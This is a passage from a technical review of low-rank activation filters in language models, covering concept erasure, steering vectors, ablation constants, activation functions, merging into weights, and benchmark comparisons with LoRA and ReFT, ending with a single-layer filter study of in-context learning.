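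The constant does not affect whether the erasure succeeds, because the *LEACE* condition involves only the matrix. Deleting to zero and deleting to the mean therefore hide the concept from linear classifiers equally well.

For a concept with two values, such as present and absent, at most one direction needs erasing, so the *LEACE* edit is a rank-one residual filter with a single number as its encoder bias. Once the two groups have equal means, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on expected loss, for any convex loss function. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

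Engineers often steer models with a simpler recipe. They take the difference between the average states with and without a concept, scale it to a unit vector s, and subtract (s·h)s from every state h. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this recipe matches *LEACE* when the states have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Otherwise the optimal edit needs a constant, and usually a different reading vector too. The same applies to replacing a concept with its opposite, which the simple recipe does by subtracting 2(s·h)s, so that a coordinate of 12 becomes −12. *MidSteer* shows that the smallest edit that reverses the states' covariance with the concept instead mirrors the states around their average, so if the average coordinate is 10, a coordinate of 12 becomes 8.

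Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that the zero vector is a poor default for "concept absent". Typical states lie far from zero, and most behaviours in a network are normally present to some degree. They therefore measure a concept's strength from a reference state, which turns a linear reading into an affine one. This gave more precise control over refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, than methods without a reference state. In one recurrent language model, setting the concept to zero made the output incoherent, while the version with a reference state kept it coherent. Their edit reads and writes along one direction, and its constants also lie along that direction, so a rank-one residual filter with an encoder bias can represent it.

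### Constants and the frozen layers

Adding a constant vector to every state leaves all covariances unchanged. A linear classifier retrained on the shifted states does exactly as well as before, because its own bias absorbs the shift. But the layers above the filter are frozen and cannot adjust, so the shift can change the model's answers even though the states carry the same information. For example, suppose the filter sits after the last layer, and ignore the final rescaling. If the constant raises the logit of "positive" by 1 relative to "negative", the model's answer changes on every prompt where "positive" trailed by less than 1.

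Interpretability research has directly measured how much the choice of constant matters. To see what a component of a model contributes, researchers replace its output with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as an arbitrary value for the model. A common alternative is the component's mean output over a chosen set of inputs. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), using the mean removes what varies across those inputs, keeps what is constant, and stays closer to the values the model usually produces.

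In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) added a third option, a constant trained by gradient descent to do the least damage. They replaced single attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small with constants while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Any constant removes everything the component conveys about the input, so constants differ only in how the later layers react to them. For the median component, the trained constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean.

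The mean is the best constant in squared distance but not for the model's predictions, so training may well move a filter's output bias away from it. Li and Janson replaced individual components, whose outputs the model adds to an otherwise intact residual stream. A filter acts on the stream itself, so these differences could be much larger or smaller.

Setting units to zero sometimes works better than setting them to their means. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that it did significantly less damage in image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10. This may be because units in such networks usually end in ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for every negative input, so the next layer would often receive zeros anyway.

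### Shifting only some of the states

Erasing a concept differs from steering towards its opposite. A model that cannot represent the difference between toxic and harmless text may still write toxic text, and possibly more of it. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the smallest affine change that gives a source concept's states the same mean as a target concept's. The optimal matrix is the identity, and the optimal constant is the target mean minus the source mean. This result is a theoretical justification for steering vectors.

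This works only because the function in Singh and colleagues shifts the source states and leaves the target states alone. Adding the constant to every state would move both means equally and leave them as far apart as before. *LEACE* applies one map to all states regardless of their labels, so it needs a matrix to bring the means together.

The shift also leaves the spread of the source states unchanged, so matching the target's spread takes a matrix as well as a constant. In one dimension, suppose the source states have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the target states have mean 10 and standard deviation 3. The shift h + 6 matches only the mean, while 3h − 2 matches both. In d dimensions, the matrix usually differs from the identity in every direction, so a low-rank filter can only partly match the spread.

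A linear filter can shift one group of states by a constant and leave another group unchanged only if the reading it uses is constant within each group. An activation function relaxes that requirement.

### Activation functions and thresholds

Applying two linear maps in a row is the same as applying one, since B(Ah) = (BA)h, so extra linear layers in the bottleneck do not enlarge the set of functions a filter can represent. An activation function between the two maps prevents them from combining into a single linear map. ReLU outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. SiLU and GELU behave like smooth versions of ReLU. SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

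Take a filter that reads the first coordinate h₁ and has an encoder bias of −2. It writes the following multiples of its writing vector:

| h₁ | Reading plus bias | Linear | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | −5 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.00 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.97 | 5.00 |

With ReLU, the filter writes 0 at h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2, and 1 at h₁ = 3. An affine function that matches it at h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 3 would write 0.5 at h₁ = 2, so no matrix and constant can reproduce the filter.

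In the linear column, the bias of −2 lowers every entry by 2, and an output bias could do the same. In the ReLU column, the bias sets the threshold at which the filter starts to act. With SiLU and GELU the threshold is soft, and states a little below it receive a small edit in the opposite direction. An output bias can't move a threshold, so the two biases have different effects when the filter has an activation function. The adapters of Houlsby and colleagues have both biases, as do those of Khazem, which use GELU.

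An activation function also makes some of a linear filter's redundant trained numbers useful. With both biases at d = 6 and r = 2, a linear filter has 32 trained numbers but only 26 degrees of freedom. A ReLU filter of the same size has 30. Doubling a unit's reading vector and bias while halving its writing vector leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), so each of the two units has one redundant number. GELU does not scale this way. Li and colleagues note that only reordering the units leaves a GELU adapter's function unchanged, so a GELU filter has all 32 degrees of freedom.

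### Gating

A ReLU unit is on for states above its threshold and off for the rest. For states that turn on the same units, the filter is affine, and only those units contribute to its edit. A filter with eight units and independent reading vectors has 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of on and off, so it can apply up to 256 different affine edits. These edits share the same eight reading vectors, writing vectors and thresholds, so training cannot adjust each one separately.

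Two units are enough to shift one group of states and not another. Let both read h₁, with encoder biases of −2 and −3, and let the second write the negative of what the first writes. The filter then adds

(ReLU(h₁ − 2) − ReLU(h₁ − 3)) w.

This is zero for h₁ = 1 and w for h₁ = 3. For h₁ = 10 it is (8 − 7)w, which is also w. The filter adds w to every state with h₁ of at least 3 and leaves every state with h₁ of at most 2 unchanged. This is the conditional shift of Singh and colleagues, as long as some reading separates the two groups with a gap between them. If the groups overlap, the filter shifts some states that it should leave unchanged, or misses some that it should shift.

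Even with an activation function, the width of the bottleneck limits the edit in two ways. The edit still depends on only r readings, and it is still confined to the r directions spanned by the decoder's columns. *LoDA* (Liu, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2025) points out the second limit for its nonlinear version of LoRA. Its variant LoDA+ can move outside those directions because it applies another nonlinear function after the decoder.

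Both versions in Liu and colleagues also keep a plain linear term next to the nonlinear one, so they can represent everything LoRA can, while a ReLU bottleneck of the same width without that term cannot. The bottleneck needs two units to pass on a reading z of either sign, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). If the readings have a known lower limit, one unit is enough, because a large encoder bias keeps it on for every state and an output bias subtracts the extra constant. SiLU and GELU are both about z/2 near zero, so a filter with very small readings and a correspondingly large decoder can approximate a linear edit as closely as desired.

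### Dead units

A ReLU unit that is off for every training state receives no gradient. Its output is zero, so the gradient for its writing vector is zero. ReLU's slope is also zero, and the gradients for the unit's reading vector and bias both contain that slope as a factor. In the example above, this happens if no training state has an h₁ above 2. The filter then works as if it had one fewer unit. The unit can recover only if something else changes, for instance if a filter lower in the model changes the states the unit receives.

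SiLU and GELU have a nonzero slope at almost every negative input, so their units can recover, though perhaps slowly. The slope of SiLU is about 0.07 at z = −1 and about −0.03 at z = −5. The slope of GELU at z = −5 is only about −0.000007, so a GELU unit that far below its threshold is nearly as dead as a ReLU unit.

A ReLU unit that is on for every state passes its pre-activation through unchanged, so it adds no nonlinearity. If each unit is either always on or always off, the filter is affine on the data, even though its formula contains a ReLU.

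### Merging into the model's weights

A linear filter placed after a weight matrix W₀ with bias b₀ still merges when it has biases of its own, because

(I + BA)(W₀x + b₀) + Bb + c = (I + BA)W₀x + [(I + BA)b₀ + Bb + c].

The matrix replaces W₀ and the bracket replaces b₀. Li and colleagues' *Categorical Atlas* stresses that this works only if the layer has a bias. In Llama-type models, the layers that write to the residual stream have no bias. An engineer can add one with almost no loss of speed, but the merged model then no longer has the original architecture.

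Constants are easier to merge into a model's existing parameters than low-rank edits to the residual stream. A constant added after a block can go into the bias of the block's last layer, if that layer has one, because the block's output is added to the stream. Li and colleagues know of no such way to merge LoReFT's low-rank edit at positions inside the network. LoReFT also edits only selected tokens, whereas a weight matrix applies the same transformation to every token.

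A filter with an activation function cannot be merged exactly into a layer of the form Wx + b, because the layer is affine in x and the filter's edit is not. If each of the filter's units is always on or always off across the training data, the filter is affine on that data, and an engineer could merge that affine map. The merged model would give the wrong edit to any later input that switches one of those units.

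## Injected filters compared with weight updates, in theory and on benchmarks

In March 2026, Adila and colleagues worked out when a filter can replace fine-tuning. They compared small changes to the states inside one block with small changes to its weights and concluded that the filter should go at the post-block position. They also tested post-block filters on six datasets.

### Small changes to a gated MLP

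In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the MLP is a gated linear unit. It computes two vectors from its input u, applies an activation function s to one, multiplies the two entry by entry (written ⊙), and maps the result back to d numbers:

MLP(u) = W_down k, with k = s(p) ⊙ q, p = W_gate u and q = W_up u.

In Llama 3.2-1B, p, q and k have 8,192 entries each, four times as many as u.

Suppose a filter in front of the MLP changes u by a small amount Δu. Ignoring products of small changes, the output changes by

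W_down [s′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (W_gate Δu) + s(p) ⊙ (W_up Δu)],

where s′ is the slope of s. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by

ΔW_down k + W_down [s′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (ΔW_gate u) + s(p) ⊙ (ΔW_up u)].

The two brackets have the same form, and they are equal if W_gate Δu = ΔW_gate u and W_up Δu = ΔW_up u. But the first expression has no counterpart to ΔW_down k, the effect of fine-tuning the last matrix. If W_down were zero, editing the MLP's input could not change its output, but fine-tuning W_down could still produce any linear function of k.

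In their earlier blog post, Adila and Cooper describe the limit as the span of W_down's columns, since an edit before the MLP can move the output only within that span. In Llama 3.2-1B, W_down has 8,192 columns in a 2,048-dimensional space, so they probably span all of it, and some Δu can usually produce the change required for any one token. Doing this for every token is harder, because the right Δu depends on p and q and so differs from token to token, and a low-rank filter has to produce every Δu with a single map.

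A filter after the MLP handles the missing term directly. If the filter is linear and has no biases, it merges into W_down as an update BA W_down of rank at most r. LoRA on the same matrix is more flexible, because it can use any direction in the 8,192-dimensional k, while the filter can use only the 2,048 numbers that W_down computes from k. The filter can match updates to W_gate and W_up only to the extent that their effect is close to a linear function of the MLP's output.

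A filter also resembles an update to the weights that come after it. If a later matrix W multiplies h + BAh, the result is (W + WBA)h, which is equivalent to adding an update of rank at most r to W. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a version of this for edits made through sparse features, assuming that the later network is locally linear and has no residual connection. In a real transformer, the edited state also bypasses W through the residual stream, and an update to W alone cannot reproduce that part.

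### Before or after the skip connection

Adila and colleagues compare positions after the MLP using an oracle, an ideal edit equal to the fine-tuned model's state minus the base model's. In a Llama model, they found that the norm of the MLP's output was 40% to 70% of the norm of the whole block's output, depending on the layer. They infer from this that a filter on the MLP output can cover at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes.

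The norms do not support that inference. The block adds the MLP's output, m, to the rest of the stream, u, so an unrestricted edit has the same effect whether it is made before or after the addition, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix. The position matters because it determines what the filter can read. A filter on m reads only m, while a post-block filter reads u + m, which includes what attention has brought in from other tokens. If W_down is zero, m is zero for every token, so a filter on m can add only a constant, but a post-block filter can still respond to u.

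The post-block filter is also limited, because it receives only the sum of u and m and may be unable to separate them. If the vectors u and the vectors m lie in two subspaces that share only the zero vector, a projection can recover m from the sum, and the post-block filter can then match any linear filter on m exactly, at the same rank or lower.

For the general case, Adila and colleagues prove a formula for the error. Let the columns of X be the MLP outputs for a set of tokens and the columns of Y the corresponding vectors u. Let T be a linear edit made after the MLP and T′ its post-block replacement. The best T′ leaves a relative squared error of

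min ‖T′(X + Y) − TX‖² / ‖TX‖² = Σ σᵢ² sin²θᵢ / Σ σᵢ².

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of TX, and θᵢ is the angle between the i-th right singular vector of TX and the row space of X + Y. These vectors have one entry per token, so the angles depend on how the tokens are arranged relative to one another. The error is small if tokens that need similar edits also have similar states in the full stream. The best T′ is T multiplied by another matrix, so its rank is no higher than T's.

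In an example with two tokens and one-coordinate states, the MLP outputs are 1 and 1, and the rest of the stream is 1 and −1, so the sums are 2 and 0. An edit after the MLP with T = 1 adds 1 to both tokens. A linear post-block edit without a bias adds nothing to a state of zero, so its closest match adds 1 to the first token only, and half of the squared edit is lost. The formula gives the same result, since the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 0) are 45 degrees apart and sin² 45° is ½. If the rest of the stream were 3 and 3, the sums would be 4 and 4, and T′ = ¼ would match the edit exactly.

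### What a filter and a weight update each miss

Even at the post-block position, a filter and a weight update can express different functions. A block outputs x + W F(x), where x is the block's input, F(x) contains the MLP's inner features and W is the MLP's last matrix. Fine-tuning W changes how the block uses F(x) but leaves x unchanged. A linear post-block filter acts on the sum, so it changes x and W F(x) together.

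Adila and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions, with x and F(x) = ReLU(x) both on the first axis. The base model outputs (x + F(x), 0). Fine-tuning W can reach

(x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)),

and a linear filter can reach

(β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))).

Suppose the task requires the output (|x|, 0). Fine-tuning W alone fails at x = −1, because F(x) is zero there and the first coordinate stays at −1. The filter alone also fails, because the first coordinate is 2 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, and no single factor β₁ turns both into 1. Using both methods solves the task, because |x| = −x + 2F(x). The weight update changes x + F(x) into x − 2F(x), and the filter multiplies the result by −1.

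The example is deliberately narrow. Fine-tuning the matrices inside F could help if it let F pass x through linearly. A filter could also treat x and F(x) separately if they pointed in different directions, but it would need large coefficients if those directions were close.

For attention, *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, an abstract from an ICML 2026 workshop, compares rank-one LoRA updates with steering along a fixed direction. The setting is linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax. An attention layer gives each token j in the context a weight aⱼ and adds

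W_O W_V Σ aⱼxⱼ

to the stream. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the layer writes, and the query and key matrices determine the weights aⱼ.

Adding a rank-one matrix with writing vector w to W_O shifts the layer's output along w for every input, and adding it to W_V shifts the output along W_O w. In both cases only the size of the shift varies, so the abstract's theorem holds for any data. A rank-one query or key update instead changes the attention weights aⱼ, which shifts the output by W_O W_V Σ Δaⱼxⱼ, whose direction depends on the tokens in the context.

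In the accompanying experiments, updates to the value and output matrices produced exactly rank-one shifts. Updates to the query and key matrices produced shifts in more directions and needed larger weight changes to affect behaviour to a comparable degree. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and their effect was not additive with that of the value and output updates.

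A rank-one filter can therefore shift a state in the same direction as a rank-one value or output update. The size of the shift may still be wrong, because the filter computes it from the token's own state, while attention computes it from the whole context. No rank-one filter can reproduce a query or key update that shifts states in different directions in different contexts.

### Results on six datasets

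The main tests placed a linear filter of rank 8, with a residual path and no biases, after every block. BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, Winogrande has fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options, and ARC Challenge has multiple-choice science questions. GSM8K and AQuA contain math word problems, and ListOps contains long nested expressions to evaluate. For each method, Adila and colleagues chose the best of five learning rates on validation data and averaged five runs, except for full fine-tuning, which they ran once.

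On the three smaller models, the average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Filter | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA averaged +0.1 and ReFT −2.8. On the same model, the filter beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 points on BoolQ, 0.8 on Winogrande and 1.9 on ListOps, and trailed it by 0.6 on GSM8K. Adila and colleagues report an average gap for the filter of 0.2% to 0.9% in the paper's abstract and 0.4% to 1.5% in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version.

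LoRA also had rank 8 but trained roughly ten times as many parameters, so the filter did well for its size. It is less clear whether the filter was more accurate than LoRA. LoRA's deficit on Gemma came entirely from ListOps, where it fell 12.2 points short and its five runs had a standard deviation of 9.3. Over the other five datasets, LoRA averaged 0.4 points above full fine-tuning and the filter averaged 0.7 below. On Llama-3.2-1B, the filter led with or without ListOps. Winogrande does little to distinguish the methods on Gemma, because they all scored between 49% and 52%, close to chance on a task with two options.

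Adila and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions with answers. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo and the win rate is corrected for length:

| Method | Rank | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | – | 11.49 |
| Filter with SiLU | 16 | 11.34 |
| Linear filter | 16 | 11.00 |
| ReFT at all layers | 16 | 10.96 |
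| LoRA | 8 | 10.52 |
| LoRA | 16 | 9.59 |
| ReFT at four layers | 4 | 9.50 |

The standard errors are between 0.40 and 0.53, so the top five are hard to separate. The filters used one fixed learning rate here, while full fine-tuning and LoRA each used the better of two.

The last test applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, using an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. The model solved 10.2% of the problems before training. LoRA raised this to 81.5%, the linear filter to 84.3% and the filter with SiLU to 84.7%, averaged over three seeds, with standard deviations below one point. The starting score is very low for a model already trained to reason, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected format.

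### Why ReFT does worse here

ReFT's large deficits are surprising because it beat LoRA on commonsense questions in its own paper. In their blog post, Adila and Cooper attribute the deficits to where ReFT makes its edits. But the method in *ReFT* also edits the residual stream, so position can explain the deficits only if the ReFT baseline didn't follow that design.

ReFT edits a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, while Adila and colleagues' filter edits every token, which is also the default in SprocketLab's *steerling*, the code for their paper. For ReFT, they tried editing the last prompt token alone or the first seven and last seven. A ListOps expression is long, so ReFT edits only a small part of it, and on the two 1B models it fell 15.5 and 16.9 points short on that dataset. *ReFT* gives a related reason for trailing LoRA on arithmetic, that an edit to the prompt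 has less effect as the generated answer gets longer.

Positions are unlikely to fully explain the result, because ReFT also lost 20.4 points on ARC Challenge with Gemma and 18.1 on Winogrande with Qwen, both of which have short prompts. Tuning and training time differed too. *ReFT* tuned the layers and the number of edited positions together with the training settings, and trained for 6 epochs on commonsense questions and 12 on arithmetic. Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer and trained for one epoch, or three on GSM8K.

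*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) suggests that ReFT is sensitive to its rank. It compares ReFT and LoRA at ranks 1, 4 and 8 in four settings, averaging scores over ten tasks. Raising the rank from 1 to 8 lowered ReFT's average from 84.9% to 64.2% in one setting and raised it from 76.8% to 80.1% in another, while LoRA's average changed by less than two points in all four. In the AlpacaEval test, where ReFT had the same rank as the filter and was applied at every layer, it scored within 0.04 points of the linear filter.

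### Constant vectors, rank and activation functions

Adila and colleagues also tested two much smaller edits after every block: a constant vector, and a rank-one filter with twice as many trained numbers. The average differences from full fine-tuning were:

| Model | Constant vector | Rank-one filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
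| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

The rank-one filter was not guaranteed to beat a constant vector, because without a bias it cannot represent one exactly. It can come close only if some projection of the hidden state has nearly the same value for all states.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the constant vector leads because of Winogrande, where it scored 57.6% against the rank-one filter's 52.0%. The filter was ahead on four of the other five datasets. On Gemma, the filter's lead is largest on BoolQ, where it scored 83.1% against the vector's 74.2%. On Qwen, both did poorly on ListOps, with 65.3% for the vector and 63.6% for the rank-one filter, but the rank-8 filter reached 74.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies in the paper imply an average of −1.4 for the vector rather than the stated −1.7, which would shrink the filter's lead to half a point.

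The constant vectors also allow a fairer test of where to intervene than ReFT does. LoFiT, an earlier method that steers individual attention heads, trains about as many parameters. It averaged −7.3 on Llama-3.2-1B and −9.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, well behind the vectors after each block, but slightly ahead of them on Gemma (−4.5) and Qwen (−2.3). Most of its deficit on the 8B model comes from Winogrande, where it scored 48.7%, no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the 8B averages are −3.2 for LoFiT and −1.7 for the vectors.

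Constant vectors have also done well in image and video generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tests how well they reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning, compared with LoRA modules of the same size (rank 1 or 2). LoRA had no detectable advantage, even though its edits depend on the input.

Adila and colleagues trained filters on Winogrande with Qwen 3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to see how rank and activation function interact with model size. With the three larger models, linear filters and filters with an activation function performed about equally well, and accuracy was stable across ranks. With the smallest model, higher ranks lowered accuracy and made it more variable. They conclude that linear edits are largely sufficient and that a filter's position matters more than its capacity.

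However, Winogrande is a poor dataset for detecting an effect of rank. On Qwen 3 4B, a constant vector scored 79.0%, a rank-1 filter 80.2%, a rank-8 filter 80.6% and, in another test, a rank-64 filter 82.5%. The same model's ListOps score rose 10.4 points between ranks 1 and 8, so a sweep on ListOps might well have led to a different conclusion.

In the earlier blog post, Adila and Cooper found that the oracle's edits lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, but that the best linear map from states to those edits imitated the fine-tuned model about as badly as ReFT or worse. This gave a reason to expect an activation function to help. When they trained filters directly on the tasks, linear ones still did better on 1B models, while filters with SiLU were usually better on 4B models. A trained filter only has to produce the right answers, not reproduce the fine-tuned model's states, which may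 be why a linear one often suffices.

### Training weights and a filter together

Adila and colleagues found that simply training LoRA and a filter at the same time barely improved on either one alone, although training both should help if weight updates and filters can express different functions. At the start of training, both gradients contain the same matrix of remaining errors, so both updates tend to follow the directions where the error is largest. In a Llama model on Winogrande, the leading directions of the two updates were almost identical.

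Their remedy is to make the filter write only in directions that LoRA does not use. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the columns of LoRA's decoder, they replace the filter's decoder B with

(I − VVᵀ)B.

The experiments covered three models and three datasets, with LoRA at rank 8 and the filter at rank 64. The constrained version beat unconstrained joint training in seven of the nine model-dataset combinations and tied in one. It beat both of its components in six.

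Joint training beat a single rank-16 LoRA module, which trains slightly more parameters, in five combinations, matched it in one and did worse in three. The paper's headline gain of up to 3.8 points matches the BoolQ result on Llama-3.2-1B, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA 84.7%. Rank-16 LoRA scored 88.4% there, so doubling LoRA's rank raised the score almost as much as adding the filter. On Winogrande with the same model, rank-16 LoRA scored 64.3% and joint training 59.3%, although results on that dataset varied by four or five points between runs.

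### Filters at every layer and at one layer

All of these results come from placing filters after every block. Each filter can build on the edits made in earlier blocks, and sixteen rank-8 filters can write along up to 128 directions in total, so a single rank-8 filter may do much worse. Adila and colleagues list filtering after every block among their limitations, because their results don't separate the effect of the post-block position from the effect of editing every layer.

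*SKILL2STEER* (Li and Chen, 2026) later used the same arrangement. It describes a trained network that converts a document describing a skill, such as how to search for information, into rank-8 filters with SiLU for all 36 blocks of Qwen3-8B. The filters act on every token and contain 2.36 million numbers per skill. On 3,125 questions that the model answered using a search engine, they raised exact-match accuracy from 28.1% to 37.9%. A method that generates LoRA weights reached 35.6% with 9.25 times as many numbers per skill.

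The filters seem to have changed the model's general behavior more than they conveyed the document's content. On questions that need one fact, accuracy was 47.9% with filters for a document from an unrelated domain and 46.6% with filters for the correct document. The filters made the model search first and answer briefly, cutting its average output per step from 2,238 characters to 45. With random edits of the same size, accuracy was roughly the same as without filters. The filters had little effect at half their trained strength, and the model broke down at 1.5 times that strength.

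In *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how applying LoRA to fewer layers affects performance and training speed. Adapting 5 of 35 layers in Qwen3-8B lowered performance by 9% to 17% compared with adapting all of them, but sped up training by 55% to 75%. They recommend spreading the chosen layers over the depth of the model.

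Adila's follow-up post, *pre MLP steering*, describes editing one layer at a time with oracle edits taken from a fine-tuned model. The results show how far the later layers respond to a good edit, but not whether a low-rank filter could learn one. On Winogrande, edits before the MLP brought a Llama model closer to its fine-tuned version at many layers, especially in the middle. In a Gemma model, these edits had almost no effect beyond the first layer, but edits after the MLP were effective in the middle layers. Adila suspected that Gemma's activation function, GELU, was suppressing the signal, but the terms through which it would do so had similar sizes in both models, and the cause remains unknown.

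## An experiment with a single-layer filter that has no residual path

Cho and colleagues trained one filter at one layer and left out the residual path, so the later layers received only what had passed through the bottleneck. They used the filter to study why solved examples in a prompt help a language model. On classification tasks, a bottleneck of just two numbers was enough for a large gain in accuracy. They interpret this to mean that the model's state already contained the answer and that the filter helped by removing everything else. The experiment is good evidence that the state contained the answer, but weaker evidence that removal explains the gain, because a trained filter also adds something of its own to the state.

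### The hypothesis

A few-shot prompt gives the model several solved examples, called demonstrations, before the query. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from demonstrations without further training.

A zero-shot prompt often doesn't specify the task. For "Donald Trump, label:", Llama 3.2-1B gave its highest score to "President", and "Republican", "American", "Human" and "Male" also scored well. All of these are sensible continuations, but only "Male" is right if the task is to name a person's gender. Demonstrations that label Joe Biden "Male" and Florence Nightingale "Female" make that task clear.

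When Cho and colleagues gave Llama 3.2-1B eight demonstrations that never included the correct label, it averaged 14.5% across six tasks, compared with 1.0% for zero-shot prompts. Induction heads, a common explanation of in-context learning, cannot supply a label that is missing from the prompt, because they are attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy the token that followed it.

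They therefore propose that the last token's state in a zero-shot prompt mixes information for many tasks, and that the information needed for any one task lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They call it the task-verbalization subspace because it determines both the task and the words used for the answer, such as "positive" or "+". On this view, demonstrations help by removing the information outside the subspace, and a trained filter that keeps only the information inside it should have a similar effect on a zero-shot prompt.

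### The filter and the cut

The filter computes h′ = D(Eh + b), with no activation function and no output bias. Cho and colleagues placed it after the model's first l blocks and applied it only to the last token of the prompt, whose final state determines the answer. At r = 2 in Llama 3.2-1B, the filter discards at least 2,046 of the state's 2,048 directions, and its encoder bias cannot set them to their average values instead of zero.

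Cutting the last token off from earlier tokens in all later layers stops the model from getting around this bottleneck. Without the cut, the last token could read the film review again one block later, and the filter might only signal "judge the sentiment". 趙, 楊 and colleagues (2026) explain in *文脈内学習におけるタスク指向情報除去のメカニズム*, a shorter Japanese account by the same team, that the cut excludes any information the token might gain from the context after filtering. With the cut, two prompts that give the same r readings must get the same answer. If the model does better than it could by always giving one answer, the r readings carry information about the query.

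The cut also restricts where a filter can work. The last token's representation must already contain the necessary information when it reaches the filter, so a filter in an early layer has little information to pass on.

Cho and colleagues trained each filter on 2,048 zero-shot prompts, for 256 updates with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, and tested it on 512 held-out prompts.

The study covers six models: Llama 3.2-1B, Llama 3-8B, Llama 3-13B Instruct, and three versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Four of the six classification tasks concern sentiment: SST-2 and MR (film reviews, two labels), SST-5 (film reviews, five labels) and FP (financial news, three labels). The other two are sorting news by topic and telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

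An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the exact label a higher probability than every other token in its vocabulary, so "good" in place of "positive" scores nothing. Under this rule, Llama 3.2-1B got 4.5% on SST-2 from zero-shot prompts and 0% on three of the other tasks. On a task with two equally common labels, picking one of them at random would get about 50%.

### Accuracy by layer and rank

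Cho and colleagues measured SST-2 accuracy on Llama 3.2-1B with filters at layers 0 to 16 and a maximum rank r of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 2,048. A maximum rank of 2, or 0.1% of the state's dimensions, was enough to raise accuracy far above the zero-shot level. They report consistent results for the other models and classification tasks. Accuracy began to rise at the layers where, by a separate measure, the last token's state became a good summary of the sentence, as one would expect when no residual path bypasses the filter.

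The gain has two parts, learning to write a label and using information about the review, and a filter at layer 0 isolates the first. This filter acts before the first block. The last token of the prompt is always a colon, and at that point its state is the same for every review. Because of the cut, no information about the review can reach the colon later either, so the model has to give every prompt the same answer. Training can still teach the filter to produce "positive" every time, which is right about half the time on a balanced task. On SST-2, then, accuracy can rise from 4.5% to about 50% without any information about the review. Any further gain has to come from the state.

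When a rank-one filter is placed after the last block, only a rescaling and the matrix that scores the vocabulary follow it. The filter outputs zw, where w is its writing vector and z = v·h + b is its reading of the state h, with reading vector v and bias b. The rescaling removes the size of z but keeps its sign, so the model can rank the vocabulary in only two ways, one the reverse of the other. If training finds a w that puts "positive" first in one ranking and "negative" first in the other, the filter acts as a linear classifier that predicts one of those words for each class. It discards nearly everything else in the state, but its accuracy comes from a good reading vector and from having learned the two words.

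The case r = 0 is less informative than it looks, because the filter then outputs the zero vector rather than a trained constant. The layers of a Llama model have no biases, so once the residual path is cut, a zero state stays zero through every later layer. All 128,256 tokens get the same probability, and the loss is ln 128,256, or about 11.8, for any prompt.

At r = 2,048, the filter can represent any linear map, including the identity, so its width does not force it to remove anything. If a filter this wide performs as well as a narrow one, forced removal cannot explain the gain. A wide filter may still have a low effective rank after training, which its singular values would show.

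### Replacing the labels

One test separates what the two maps do. Cho and colleagues trained a filter on SST-2 with the labels "positive" and "negative" and then changed the labels to "A" and "B". They retrained either the whole filter or one of its maps, with the other frozen:

| Retrained part | Accuracy with the new labels |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 0.88 |
| Decoder only | 0.84 |
| Encoder only | 0.00 |

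The old encoder was nearly as useful for the new labels as a retrained one. Cho and colleagues conclude that the encoder extracts the information the task needs, independently of the answer words, and that the decoder turns it into particular words. They think the decoder does this by aligning the state with the vectors the model uses to score those words.

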